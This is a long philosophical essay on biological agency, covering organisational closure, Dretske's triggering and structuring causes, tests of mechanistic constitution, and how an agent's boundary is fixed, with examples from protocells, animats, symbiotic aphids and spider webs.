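The philosopher Justin Garson objected in 2017 and 2019 that accounts of this kind explain biological function in terms that also apply to many things that are plainly not alive. Montévil and Mossio hold that a part has a function when it acts as a constraint within a closed organisation. In Garson's simplified version, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it helps the trait persist.

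Garson gives the example of a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out the scientists, but doing so is not its function. Garson's other example is panic disorder, in which each attack leaves a person more nervous and so makes another attack more likely. The disorder keeps itself going, yet it seems to be a malfunction.

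The leak matters for agency as well as for function. It affects its surroundings, and that effect keeps it in existence, so an account of agency that required only these two things would count the leak as an agent.

The full definition of closure excludes the leaking pipe. The hole is a constraint on the gas, but the gas only prevents the hole from being repaired. It does not produce or repair the hole or any other constraint the hole depends on. Mossio and Alvaro Moreno give a similar example of billiard balls that knock one another around a frictionless table forever. Each movement helps cause later ones, but nothing in the loop makes the balls or the table.

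Panic disorder needs a different reply, because it occurs inside an organism that does have closure. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, points out that a part of a larger closed system does not count as closed by itself. Whether the disorder has a function therefore depends on what it contributes to the whole person. A nervous system that signals danger when there is none is failing to regulate the person's heart and breathing properly, even though the failure perpetuates itself.

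These replies make closure stricter, which causes a problem for the protocell. $A$, $B$ and $C$ turn into one another, as clouds and rivers do, so they look like materials rather than constraints. The only obvious constraint is the membrane, and closure requires at least two. One could answer that the whole cycle acts like an enzyme, because it turns food into membrane and gives back the $A$ it started with. The cycle and the membrane would then be two constraints that depend on each other. This is plausible, but it means the verdict on the protocell can depend heavily on how we describe it.

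Mossio and Bich accept that a non-living system with closure would have purposes of its own, though they expect that it would have to be complex enough to be on the edge of life. They leave open whether simpler self-organising systems have a more basic kind of self-determination. They add that rival accounts face the same difficulty with non-living systems. If purposes come from natural selection, some crystals might have them, since they may be able to reproduce with inherited variations.

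Rider thinks the argument over counterexamples is largely irrelevant. He regards closure as a general model that simplifies to cover many cases, and would judge it by how well it guides research. For example, Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto used it to study how breast cells form tissue in a three-dimensional gel. The cells change the fibres around them, and the fibres affect how the cells arrange themselves. Treating the fibres, nutrients and mechanical forces as constraints helps researchers vary them separately and see what each contributes.

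This is a good defence of closure as a research tool, but it gives less support to Barandiaran's claim that agency marks a real difference between kinds of system. A criterion that also applied to gas leaks would not establish that difference, even if it were useful in studying breast tissue. Barandiaran still needs the stricter definition and the condition that the system is the source of its interactions.

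### Whose standard of success?

In Tsiokos's ring world, the modeller decides which states are safe. If he had required five units in the budget instead of one, the viability kernel might have been smaller without any change in the system. Someone modelling the protocell has less freedom. If the membrane loses ten molecules a minute, a modeller who called an intake of eight safe would be wrong, because eight is too few to sustain it.

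Mossio and Bich find a similar weakness in the theory of feedback control. That theory defines a system's goal as the range in which it keeps some variable. The definition is the same whether a designer chose the range, as with a thermostat, or the system needs to stay within it to survive, as with body temperature. So the theory misses what they consider distinctive about organisms.

A viability kernel can likewise be calculated regardless of where the limits come from. A modeller could define the safe states as those in which the protocell's reactions and membrane can continue, and then remove the states from which it cannot avoid collapse. The kernel and the organisational account are therefore compatible. The organisational account gives a reason for choosing one set of safe states over another, and the kernel shows which states in that set allow the protocell to avoid collapse.

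A modeller still has to decide whether a protocell has survived if it grows and divides into two, how long a protocell must last, and how much its chemistry can change before it counts as a different system. López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge this when they ask researchers to state the boundary and the measures of viability in advance. The protocell's norms are independent of the modeller only after the modeller has made these choices.

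One might also doubt that they are norms. An ice cube lasts only if its surroundings stay cold, but we don't conclude that they ought to stay cold. Mossio and Bich would reply that a closed organisation helps to bring about the conditions it needs, whereas an ice cube in a freezer does not. This gives a standard by which the protocell's activity can succeed or fail. It does not show that the protocell's survival is good, or that the protocell wants to survive, but Barandiaran's account of basic agency doesn't require either.

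The standard is also narrow. It explains why taking in food can be an action, but not why a honeybee's fatal sting or a stone thrown for fun should be one. Barandiaran expects the explanation to come from further kinds of organisation, in the brain and in society, that grew out of metabolic organisation and have needs of their own. A habit of throwing stones might then sustain itself somewhat as a metabolism does. He would still have to explain why the habit gives the thrower a norm of her own when panic disorder does not.

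## Whether enabling is causing, constituting or neither

In a protocell, the membrane holds the reactions together and the reactions produce new membrane, so it is natural to say that each helps cause the other to last. This raises a problem for Tsiokos, who defines agenthood as enablement across layers and agency as causation within one. If enabling is just causing, both definitions use the same relation, although he claims they use different ones.

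His own experiments make the problem acute. When he disables repair in the ring world, the viability kernel is empty, so a change made from outside has eliminated the agent. Interventionists identify causes through such changes. If a biologist removed a gene and the embryos died, she would conclude that the gene was a cause of their survival. Repair seems to be a cause of the agent's existence for the same reason.

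Part of this objection depends on what the experiment changed. Disabling repair alters the table of transition probabilities, so it resembles an intervention on a mechanism variable. The empty kernel then follows from the new table by calculation. It means that the system can no longer be sure of lasting, which becomes true the moment repair is gone. Similarly, if a landlord removes the only staircase in a building, the top floor becomes unreachable at once. That is a fact about the new layout, whereas the people upstairs running out of food a few days later is an effect of the removal.

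But this doesn't save the distinction, because the critic can talk about the breakdown instead of the kernel. When a real organism stops repairing itself, the loss of repair eventually causes it to break down.

### Causes that set up other causes

One response is to accept that enabling is causing and to distinguish two kinds of cause, as the philosopher Fred Dretske did in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). When a room gets colder and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is whatever makes the thermostat turn on the furnace rather than, say, open the garage door. It could be the wiring or the electrician's work in connecting it. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the programming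 are the structuring causes.

Dretske described the wiring as a background condition that *enables* one event to cause another, so he was already using "enable" for a kind of cause. On this view, a thrower's decision triggers the swing of her arm, and the processes that keep her nerves and muscles working are structuring causes of the swing. They explain why such a decision moves an arm at all, but not why the arm moved at that moment.

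This preserves a real difference, but not quite the one Tsiokos wants. The same event can be a triggering cause of one thing and a structuring cause of another. When the electrician tightens a screw, this triggers the flow of current through a new connection, and it is also a structuring cause of every later time the furnace comes on. So the distinction between triggering and structuring causes does not sort events into those that enable and those that merely cause.

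The category of structuring causes is also too broad. The wiring between a timer and a street lamp is a structuring cause of the lamp's coming on, but it doesn't keep any agent in existence. Practice can likewise be a structuring cause of a thrower's accuracy without affecting whether she survives. Dretske used the distinction to argue that what an animal's internal states represent can be a structuring cause of its behaviour, even though biological events trigger it. If Tsiokos adopted the distinction as it stands, some of a person's reasons for acting would count as enabling conditions, as her heartbeat does.

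### When there is no action to set

Tsiokos distinguishes enablement from causation differently. Setting the angle of a throw to thirty degrees requires a thrower. Without one, the angle has no value, rather than a value of zero, and nobody can intervene on it. Enablement would then be a precondition for making causal claims about actions, not a cause or a part of them.

This is correct but incomplete. "The angle affects where the stone lands" does presuppose that somebody is throwing, but a model can include another variable, which is 1 if there is a thrower and 0 if there is not, and the things that keep her alive affect its value. If a fire destroys a half-built piano, the fire is the reason there is no piano, even though the piano never had a pitch for the fire to change. A modeller could also give the action variable an extra value, "none", so that killing the thrower would change the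 variable's value, as any other cause might.

The reply also fits the ring world badly. After Tsiokos disables repair, the moves left and right are still in the transition table, even though his convention sets empowerment to zero. An agent can lose the ability to survive before it stops existing. Someone who has swallowed a slow poison with no antidote is outside her viability kernel, but she can still throw a stone, and her actions keep their values until she dies.

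### Parts that make up the agent

Perhaps the enabling parts constitute the agent, as muscle and bone constitute an arm. If nothing can both constitute a thing and cause it, then enabling would be different from causing. Craver and Bechtel (2007) argue in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* that nothing can do both, at least in a *mechanism*. They use "mechanism" to mean a set of parts and activities organised so that together they do something.

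The eye turns light into nerve signals. Light changes a protein in the rod cells, and this starts a series of chemical reactions that change the voltage across the cell membrane. Each step causes the next. But the change in the protein does not cause the eye to turn light into nerve signals, because it is one of the steps in that process.

Craver and Bechtel give several reasons for denying that a mechanism and its parts can be cause and effect:

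- Causes and effects have to be separate. As the philosopher David Lewis pointed out, saying a whole sentence doesn't cause you to say the first half of it.
- Causes normally come before their effects, but a part and its whole change together. If each caused the other at the same moment, each would have to act before it had acquired the power to act.
- Causation normally runs in one direction. A virus produces spots, and the spots do not produce the virus. Between part and whole, the dependence runs both ways.

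They admit that these reasons are not decisive, because someone could revise the concept of causation to avoid them. Their main point is that this revision is unnecessary, because they think any legitimate example of causation between a whole and its parts can be split into causation within one level and constitution.

Suppose a general dies of a heart attack. Her heart stops, which causes her other tissues to run out of oxygen and stop working. The failure of those tissues is her death, rather than a separate event that causes it. The same analysis works from the top down. When Hal starts a game of tennis, his cells begin to use more glucose. His playing consists partly of nerve signals that make his muscles contract. The contractions use up the cells' immediate supply of energy, and the products of that reaction allow the cells to break down more glucose.

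If we apply the method to enablement, constitution accounts for only some of it. Suppose the thrower's body replaces a worn-out muscle protein tonight. Tomorrow the new protein will help to constitute her arm, as a part of it, but the process that made the protein is a cause of the arm's good condition. Some enabling conditions aren't parts at all. The thrower needs the air around her, but it does not help to constitute her until she breathes it in.

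Even for things inside her body, the answer depends on the activity in question. Craver and Bechtel note that if damaging something stops a mechanism from working, that thing may be a component of the mechanism or only a background condition. The heart is clearly a component of the mechanism that keeps the thrower alive, but less clearly a component of the mechanism by which she throws. This suits Tsiokos fairly well, because it would let the heart constitute the thrower while only enabling the throw.

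### Testing whether something is a component

In 2007, Craver proposed *mutual manipulability* as a way to tell components from background conditions. A part's activity is a component of the whole's activity if experimenters can change either one by intervening on the other.

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, illustrate the test with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The leaves fold when certain cells suddenly release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. An experimenter can interfere with the folding by blocking the channels through which potassium leaves the cells. In the other direction, touching the plant makes it fold its leaves, and the cells release potassium. The release of potassium therefore seems to be a component of the folding.

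The thrower's heart also seems to pass the test. Stopping the heart stops the throwing, and a long bout of throwing makes the heart beat faster. So the test may fail to exclude some things one would want to call background conditions.

Baumgartner and Gebharter raise a deeper problem, similar to the one Baumgartner found with choices and brain states. The folding supervenes on the parts of the plant, so nothing can change it without changing some of them too. If folding and potassium are not causally related, the touch must affect them by two separate routes. The touch is then a common cause of both, so it is not an intervention on the folding by Woodward's original definition, which Craver used. The same is true of anything else an experimenter might do to the whole plant, so no part could pass the test.

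Woodward's amended definition allows the touch to count as an intervention, but the folding and the potassium release each change under interventions on the other, so the amended theory implies that they cause each other. The philosopher Bert Leuridan accepts something like this conclusion and treats constitution as causation that runs both ways. Baumgartner and Gebharter prefer to distinguish constitution from causation, so they also require that, for at least one possible intervention, the cause changes strictly before the effect. A component's activity overlaps in time with the activity it helps to make up, so it does not count as a cause.

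This makes the definitions consistent, but passing the test is then weak evidence of constitution, because the results would be the same if the folding and the potassium release were two separate effects of the touch. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore look for a pattern over many experiments. If the two were separate effects, somebody should eventually find a way to make the leaves fold without affecting the relevant cells. If every method anyone tries also affects those cells, constitution is the best explanation. They acknowledge that this evidence can never be conclusive.

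Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, respond that experimenters do not intervene on whole mechanisms in the first place. Touch the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head and it backs away. To find out whether a certain neuron is a component of this reflex, researchers can do three things:

- tap the worm and record whether the neuron fires;
- silence the neuron, tap the worm and see whether it still backs away;
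- stimulate the neuron without a tap and see whether the worm backs away.

The neuron also has to behave in roughly the same way in all the experiments. If a tap makes it fire in irregular bursts, then using an electrode to make it fire steadily 80 times a second proves little, even if the worm backs away. A neuron that passes these tests lies on a causal path from the tap to the retreat, and Craver and colleagues now say that to be a component is to lie on such a path.

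This avoids interventions on the whole but gives up much of the contrast between constitution and causation. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that it turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation. They add that tapping the worm changes the input to the reflex, not the reflex itself. The reflex is the relation between taps and retreats, and an experimenter might have to rewire the worm's nervous system to change that relation.

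Their point about rewiring matters most for enablement. Whatever repairs the neuron overnight keeps the wiring in place, but is not on the path from a tap to a retreat. By the new standard, it isn't a component of the reflex, although the reflex would eventually disappear without it.

Craver and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can miss components too. A bicycle, they note, needs its bottom bracket, which holds the axle that the pedals turn, but nobody can make the bicycle go by stimulating the bracket. The bracket is also a good example of a constraint, since it channels the rider's effort while staying the same. So the experiments are least informative about the structures that matter most to the organisational account, which are those that work by holding other things in place.

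### Can a whole act on its own parts?

All this assumes that constitution excludes causation. In *The Philosopher's Error*, Amin argues instead that a whole can cause changes in the parts that constitute it by constraining them. He relies on Lauren Ross's 2023 account of constraints. A riverbank limits where water can go and stays relatively fixed while the water moves, but it doesn't start the flow. It is still a cause in the interventionist sense, because moving the bank changes the flow.

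Amin claims that constraining causes share the features that supposedly set constitution apart from causation. On his account, they act at the same time as the things they affect, influence runs both ways, and the cause is not fully distinct from what it affects. He concludes that a higher-level mechanism can constrain the lower-level mechanisms that make it up.

Amin's example is the brain's network of physical connections. Weninger and colleagues compared a model of the real network with a model of a randomised network that had similar overall numbers and strengths of connections. Moving between patterns of brain activity took less energy in the model of the real network, and the difference was greatest for reaching statistically rare patterns, which carry the most information. He takes this to show that the network as a whole constrains lower-level processes in the brain.

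The comparison suggests that the layout of the connections matters. But on Ross's account, a constraint is external to the process it limits, and Amin says the network is external to the patterns of activity. If so, the patterns are not parts of the network, just as the water is not part of the riverbank. In that case, a large, slow structure is influencing small, fast processes, which Craver and Bechtel can accept because they deny only that a whole causes changes in its own components.

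Amin also discusses a harder case from Woodward. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects whether the channels in the membrane open, and the channels are part of the membrane. They respond after a very short delay, as one would expect of an effect. Woodward says the *variables* in a causal claim have to be distinct, even if the things they describe are not, though he too rejects the idea of a whole acting on its parts. Amin finds this combination odd. But one can explain the case without a whole acting on its parts, because the voltage comes from charged particles on the two sides of the membrane, which are distinct from the channels that respond to them.

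*Diachronic Constitution* disputes a different assumption, that constitution holds at an instant while causation takes time. When a loud noise makes the people in a busy square run in the same direction, the movement of the crowd depends on each person's running and also influences where each person runs. *Diachronic Constitution* calls this *continuous reciprocal causation* and argues that, in systems like this, constitution is causation of this kind. It also uses the example of water. Water molecules constantly form small clusters that break up and form again, and the familiar properties of water come from this process rather than from the arrangement of the molecules at any one instant.

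Many wholes, such as a cell's metabolism, exist only over a stretch of time, and something can be a temporal part of such a whole without causing it. The first piece in a concert is part of the concert but does not cause it. The crowd can also be divided in Craver and Bechtel's way. A woman in the crowd runs because the people near her started running a moment earlier. The crowd includes her, but her own running did not help make her start.

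Defenders of continuous reciprocal causation would reject this analysis, because they deny that causes have to be separate from their effects. The dispute is then more about what should count as causation than about crowds. Even so, considering time helps with enablement, because whether an animal's repair processes are constituents or causes can depend on the timescale. Over a whole day, they are part of the larger process that is the animal's life, but from one hour to the next they cause the condition it is in.

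### Causation between levels without a whole acting on its parts

Mossio and colleagues agree with Craver and Bechtel that a whole does not act on its own constituents. But they describe organisational closure as a distinctive *causal regime* and think it involves causation between levels.

Mossio and colleagues first have to answer Kim's exclusion argument, which threatens to make any higher-level cause redundant. They do so by claiming less for wholes than many defenders of emergence have. A wheel has no powers beyond those of its molecules *arranged as a wheel*, because it consists of the molecules in that arrangement. But it has powers that half a wheel, a heap of the same molecules, and the things around it all lack. Mossio and colleagues call the wheel's properties emergent only by comparison with these.

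Kim's argument has little force against such a modest claim, but the claim applies very widely. Mossio and colleagues accept that every chemical bond is emergent in their sense. Organisms are distinctive because their constraints depend on one another.

Blood vessels show how a constraint can make a difference without breaking any physical law. They reliably carry oxygen close to every cell in the body. Without them, the oxygen would spread by diffusion, and it would be physically possible but extremely unlikely for enough of it to reach every cell.

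Mossio and colleagues then distinguish two ideas that people often confuse. In *inter-level causation*, something at one level affects a separate thing at another, as blood vessels affect the movement of oxygen molecules. In *nested causation*, a whole affects its own constituents. Closure involves inter-level causation but, in their view, not nested causation.

They argue that this is compatible with an organism constantly affecting the molecules inside it, because being inside an organism is not enough to make something a constituent of its organisation. The constituents are the constraints, such as vessels, enzymes and membranes. Oxygen moving through the blood is inside the body, but it is one of the things the constraints act on. If the body builds a molecule into a constraint, the molecule becomes a constituent and the organisation no longer acts on it.

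### The molecule in the convection cell

Convection cells, the currents that form in a heated layer of liquid, illustrate the disagreement about nested causation. Billions of molecules circulate together in each hexagonal cell, and neighbouring cells turn in opposite directions.

In a passage that Mossio and colleagues quote, the philosopher Alicia Juarrero argues that once a cell has captured a molecule, the global structure constrains the molecule's behaviour. On this reading, the molecule turns clockwise because it belongs to a clockwise cell. *Diachronic Constitution* takes a similar view, and points out that once a cell has formed, its molecules can no longer move in some of the ways they could before.

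Mossio and colleagues reply that the molecule turns because of its interactions with other molecules. The convection cell is just all these molecules, including this one, and their interactions, so adding the cell as a further cause after listing the interactions counts the same thing twice. They agree that the cell helps to maintain itself, but think it does this through its surroundings. It draws in nearby liquid, which becomes part of it, and this helps to sustain the conditions under which the liquid keeps circulating.

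No experiment seems likely to settle this. Both sides would expect this molecule to stop circulating soon after someone stopped all the surrounding ones, and nobody could stop the cell while its molecules went on circulating as before. Mossio and colleagues' reading is simpler, since it explains the same facts with fewer causes.

They don't claim to have ruled out nested causation. It might be needed if a molecule followed different laws as part of a whole than alone, or if even in principle no one could work out a system's behaviour from its organised parts. They know of no biological case that clearly meets either condition. They also allow that scientists may find it useful to talk *as if* a whole acted on its parts when the full description is too complicated.

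The theorists whose work best supports Tsiokos's idea of agenthood describe the relations that sustain an organism as causal. If they are right, Tsiokos is correct that enablement crosses levels, but enablement is still a form of causation.

### A cell whose pumps stop

White blood cells, like other animal cells, have pumps in their membranes that use energy to push sodium out and bring potassium in. Mossio and colleagues include membrane pumps among the constraints that keep an organism going. Suppose a drug permanently blocks all of these pumps in a white blood cell that is crawling towards some bacteria. The times in this table are rough.

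| What happens | Time | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The drug attaches to the pumps, and they stop | Seconds to minutes | The drug causes the pumps to stop |
| The cell stops pumping out sodium | No further time | The stopping of the pumps constitutes this |
| The cell loses its ability to survive | No further time | This follows from what the cell can still do |
| Sodium builds up, water follows it in, and the cell swells | Minutes to hours | The lack of pumping causes this, across levels |
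| The cell makes fewer enzymes and less new membrane | Hours | The altered conditions inside the cell cause this |
| The constraints no longer maintain one another, and the cell is dead | No further time | The breakdown of the constraints constitutes this |

The drug comes from outside the cell, so it is an ordinary cause, like a virus that kills a general. The pumps are parts of the cell, and the cell uses them to pump out sodium. The pumps stopping and the cell ceasing to pump out sodium are therefore a single event.

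The cell's inability to survive is like the top floor being unreachable. Once the drug has blocked the pumps for good, the cell is outside its viability kernel, with no further event needed, assuming that it can't make new pumps quickly enough. If somebody could still wash the drug away, whether the cell was doomed would depend on whether the model included that person.

Then the slower effects begin. The sodium and water are not constituents of the cell's organisation, so the missing pumps affect them through inter-level causation, not nested causation. The altered balance of sodium and potassium also interferes with making proteins, including enzymes and new pumps. The failure of one constraint thus weakens the others, but always through processes that take time.

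Meanwhile, the cell may still be crawling. A nerve cell can keep firing for a while after its pumps stop because the concentration differences they built up remain, and something similar could be true here. During that time the cell's direction still has a value, and an experimenter could change it by moving the bacteria, so the action variable outlasts the ability to survive. The scent of the bacteria triggers the crawling, and the pumps' earlier work is one of its structuring causes.

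In a healthy cell, the same pump can also be a constraint, a part and a cause. Over the hundredth of a second or so it takes to move a few ions, the pump is a constraint on them and one of the parts that constitute the cell. Over days, pumps wear out and the cell replaces them. A pump that the cell broke down last week is no longer part of it, but is one of the causes of the cell being alive today.

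Someone who accepts continuous reciprocal causation would also call some of the constitutive steps causal, and Amin might too. Either way, none of the steps requires a further relation called "enabling". Each step is causal or constitutive, or it follows from the facts about what the cell can do.

Tsiokos can still distinguish agenthood from agency by what a cause affects. Suppose a second drug blocked only the receptors the cell uses to detect bacteria. The cell would crawl in the wrong direction but stay alive, at least for a time. Both drugs are causes in the same sense, but the first affects whether the cell continues to exist, while the second affects what it does. If the cell had to catch its own food, the second drug would eventually affect both.

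## What fixes the agent's boundary

Distinguishing a drug that changes what a cell does from one that ends the cell's existence requires knowing what belongs to the cell. Difference-making also requires a boundary, because it connects actions on one side with results on the other.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. For some purposes the stick is part of her, and for others it is part of her environment. Suppose she uses it to push a ball left or right. The tip goes the way her hand sends it nine times out of ten and the opposite way otherwise, and the ball always follows the tip. Her actions can carry about 0.53 bits of information to the ball if her boundary is at her hand, and 1 bit if it is at the tip.

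Tsiokos divides each detailed state into an inside, an outside and a boundary through which the two exchange information and resources. He chooses this division himself, and he lists as a limitation that the "interface is assumed, not discovered", leaving how to discover interfaces to later work. He answers the charge that his choices are arbitrary by saying that they are part of specifying a layer, and that he compares systems only under the same choices. This approach is enough for comparing two ring worlds, but a biologist couldn't use it to find the boundary of an unfamiliar organism.

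### Four choices

Abel and colleagues argue that everyone who measures agency has to make choices like these. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009 and split the last one in two. An agent must then have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in pursuit of that goal. A *reference frame* is a set of choices that lets an observer decide whether a system meets each condition.

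The stick illustrates a choice of boundary that computer scientists also face with a learning program that uses a neural network. They can treat the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers, and the choice can change some standard quantities, including which policy is best. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the causal model, as it did for the thermostat and its designers.

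Goals are harder to identify because almost anything can seem to have one. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees could have the goal of calling for 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The trivial goal of valuing every outcome equally fits any behaviour. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals. Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame.

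Whether a system adapts also depends on which changes count. A working thermostat turns the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 21, so it adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the switching rule does.

Abel and colleagues call all these choices arbitrary. They present the argument as purely philosophical, without a formal proof, and say it is unclear which rules for choosing a frame are defensible.

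The argument shows that observers have to choose, but not that every choice is equally good. The two descriptions of the thermostat are compatible, since its output changes while its rule stays the same. Anyone can accept both facts and then ask which matters for agency. The claim about sources of action is also modest. It is only that in some cases an agent can be found using one plausible set of variables but not another, which leaves open how common such cases are.

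The argument about goals is stronger, but it depends on treating an agent as something that turns inputs into outputs. For Barandiaran and colleagues, self-maintenance determines both the agent's boundary and its norms, whatever principle an observer uses to infer goals. A defender of the organisational view could therefore reply that Abel and colleagues found no fixed frame because they left out self-maintenance, though this reply works only if self-maintenance does determine a boundary.

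### Tracing an action back

We might also locate the agent by tracing the causes of an action. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much of an action's causal history lies inside the thing that acts. They used simulated creatures called animats. An animat sits at the bottom of a grid 35 squares wide while blocks fall diagonally, one per trial. It can move left or right or stand still, and it has to catch blocks of some widths and avoid others. Its brain has up to eight binary nodes: two sensors that detect a block overhead, two motors and four hidden nodes.

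Juel and colleagues evolved the animats under three conditions. For each condition, they ran 50 separate populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations, with more successful animats more likely to reproduce.

| Condition | Widths to catch | Widths to avoid | Sensors | Runs reaching 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 3 | 2 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 of 50 |
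| Hard task | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 of 50 |

Juel and colleagues identify the causes of a movement by looking for states of the sensors and hidden nodes one step earlier that the motors' state makes more probable. They measure the strength of a cause in bits, by dividing the probability of the earlier state given the motors' state by its probability if the connection between the two were cut at its weakest point, then taking the logarithm.

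In one example, an animat moves right, with its left motor off and its right motor on. The left motor is off because a sensor and a hidden node were both on, and this cause has a strength of 1.415 bits. The right motor is on because the same sensor was on and two other hidden nodes were off, which adds 0.415 bits. The two motors taken together have the same cause as the right motor alone, which adds another 0.415 bits. Juel and colleagues divide each strength equally among the nodes in the cause, so the hidden nodes get about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits. The animat's other sensor is connected to both motors but is not a cause of this movement, though it is one of the causes when the animat moves right again 17 steps later.

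The researchers then trace the causes of these causes, stopping after 15 steps or when only sensors are left. In animats with one sensor, the hidden nodes had a larger share of the causal strength than in the baseline, both one step back and over the whole history. These animats presumably used memory to make up for the missing sensor. In the hard task, the hidden nodes' share was no larger than in the baseline. But in both of the more difficult conditions, the causal histories were longer, more complex and stronger in total.

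The one-sensor results come from the 11 successful runs, so they describe animats that solved the problem, not the typical result of evolving with one sensor. The researchers also had to decide what was inside the animat before they could measure how much was caused from within. If they had counted the sensors as inside, the internal share of the causes they could find would have been 100 percent in all three conditions.

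### Borders drawn by integration

Juel and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a stricter definition, which Larissa Albantakis, the study's senior author, proposed in 2018. Under this definition, an agent is an open physical system that defines and maintains its own stable causal borders and can perform actions that originate inside them. They propose to find these borders with *integrated information theory*, Tononi's theory of consciousness, which uses much the same mathematics as their analysis of causes.

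The theory assigns an amount of integrated information to every group of nodes in a network. A group's present state can constrain its own past and future, and the group's integrated information is how much of that constraint would disappear if the group were cut in two at its weakest point. The theory draws a border around any group that has more integrated information than every group it overlaps with.

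Suppose a sensor affects two hidden nodes, which affect each other but not the sensor. Cutting the system in the direction from the hidden nodes to the sensor changes nothing, so the three nodes together have no integrated information. The two hidden nodes do have some, so the border goes around them. By this reasoning, an animat's border would exclude its sensors, which only the environment sets, and its motors, which have no influence on the hidden nodes.

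This rule doesn't depend on what the observer finds useful, although someone still has to supply the list of nodes and the length of a time step. But it covers only part of the definition. An animat's border may be self-defined, but it isn't self-maintained, because hidden nodes can strongly influence one another without repairing one another, and the animat does nothing to keep its own wiring in place.

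Ohmura and colleagues want to explain how an action starts, and they set aside the question of what determines a system's boundary as a separate one. They concede that a system which determined its own boundary could stop the regress from each cause to an earlier one, if movement is a change in that boundary. But the two questions are hard to separate, because an action can start inside a system only if something determines what is inside it.

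### Where one organism stops

Closure is supposed to provide a boundary that the agent also maintains itself. Montévil and Mossio draw this boundary around the largest set of constraints that depend on one another, which causes trouble when whole organisms depend on one another too. Aphids live on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids they need. Bacteria inside them make these amino acids and rely on the aphids for many other things. The largest closed set then includes both, and neither the aphid nor the bacteria would have closure alone. Since most organisms have close partners of some kind, closure might seldom pick out a single organism.

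Montévil and Mossio deal with some cases by requiring direct dependence. If some members of a group hunt and others cook, they depend on one another, but many steps come between the hunt and the repair of anyone's tissues, so the group doesn't count as a single closed system.

For true symbiosis, they replace the yes-or-no test with a measure called the *tendency to closure*. They count the dependencies between constraints in a small volume inside one organism, then track how the count rises as the volume grows. For example, suppose two symbiotic cells lie side by side, each with 20 internal dependencies, and two more dependencies link them. As the volume expands from left to right, the count might be 6 when it covers half of the first cell and 20 when it covers the whole cell. The count stays at 20 across the gap, then rises to 26 halfway through the second cell and 42 at its end. The pause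 at 20 marks the boundary between the cells, even though together they form one closed system.

The result depends on the direction of the expansion. If the volume grew from top to bottom, it would take in a strip of both cells at every step, and the count would rise without pausing. Montévil and Mossio say that the procedure needs some prior knowledge of where the cells are, perhaps as a hypothesis to test. So it can confirm a suspected boundary but is less suited to finding one from nothing. The procedure also measures how strong the tendency to closure is. They expect it to be stronger in a single-celled organism such as an amoeba than in a cell in an animal's body, and weaker in a film of bacteria than in a single bacterium.

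They treat the cells of an animal differently. One cell usually has too little effect on something like the body's insulin level to count as a constraint on it, but a whole tissue does count. The cell's closure can therefore be separate from the animal's and nested inside it. This makes both the cell and the animal candidates for agency, each at its own level.

### The spider and its web

Montévil and Mossio define constraints relative to a time scale. Each process has its own pace, which limits how freely an observer can move the agent's boundary, but the observer still chooses which processes to describe. Montévil and Mossio note, for example, that blood flowing through one stretch of vein has a different time scale from blood circulating around the whole body.

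The agent's boundary also depends on how long the observer chooses to watch. Many spiders rebuild their webs about once a day. During a single hour, the web helps to feed the spider but nothing is producing it, so it is outside the closed set, like a hermit crab's shell. Over a week, the spider's silk glands produce the web, and the web catches the food that maintains the glands. The web now depends directly on one constraint and helps to maintain others, which is all that membership requires, so the spider's boundary extends to the edge of its web.

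Montévil and Mossio would choose the week, because they require a period long enough to cover the time scales of all the constraints that make up the system. For an adult mammal, they suggest anything from a fraction of a second to a substantial part of its life, to include the upkeep of its bones. They have a good reason to exclude the hour, since a snapshot would also leave out much of the body. But their requirement is partly circular, because one needs to know which constraints make up the system to know how long to watch, and one has to watch to find out which ones do.

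Extending the period until no more constraints join the set would avoid the circle, but a beaver's set might then include its dam over a lifetime, and other members of the species over many generations. Stopping at the end of one life avoids the second result, but only by assuming the individual whose boundary was in question.

Closure therefore rules out most possible boundaries but still leaves some choice among the rest. Whatever period of observation we choose, the moon is not part of the spider, because nothing the spider does maintains the moon. The web is a real borderline case, and the theory's ability to show why may be an advantage.

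### A lens of the system's own

An observer's way of describing a system determines which differences between its states count, but some systems may also determine this themselves. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) distinguishes the way a system compresses its own detailed states from the way an observer does. In the bacterium *E. coli*, thousands of receptor molecules jointly set the level of one signalling protein, which controls how the flagella rotate. If two arrangements of the receptors produce the same level, the flagella respond to both in the same way, so the cell merges the two arrangements regardless of how a biologist describes them.

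For Horibe and Suzuki, an agent must compress its states in this way, and the compressed variables must in turn constrain the details. The purpose must also be the system's own. They apply these conditions to several systems:

- A rolling stone compresses nothing.
- A Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate the steam supply to an engine, fails because the arms act on the valve directly, without compression.
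- A language model compresses its input and lets the result constrain its output, but it fails because people set its training objective.
- A bacterium is a minimal agent, and a human being is a maximal one.

The verdict on the governor is doubtful. The angle of its arms reflects the engine's speed, and many combinations of steam pressure and load give the same speed. This seems to be compression in the same sense that the bacterium's signal is, and that signal is also a direct physical influence. If so, the observer still decides what counts as compression.

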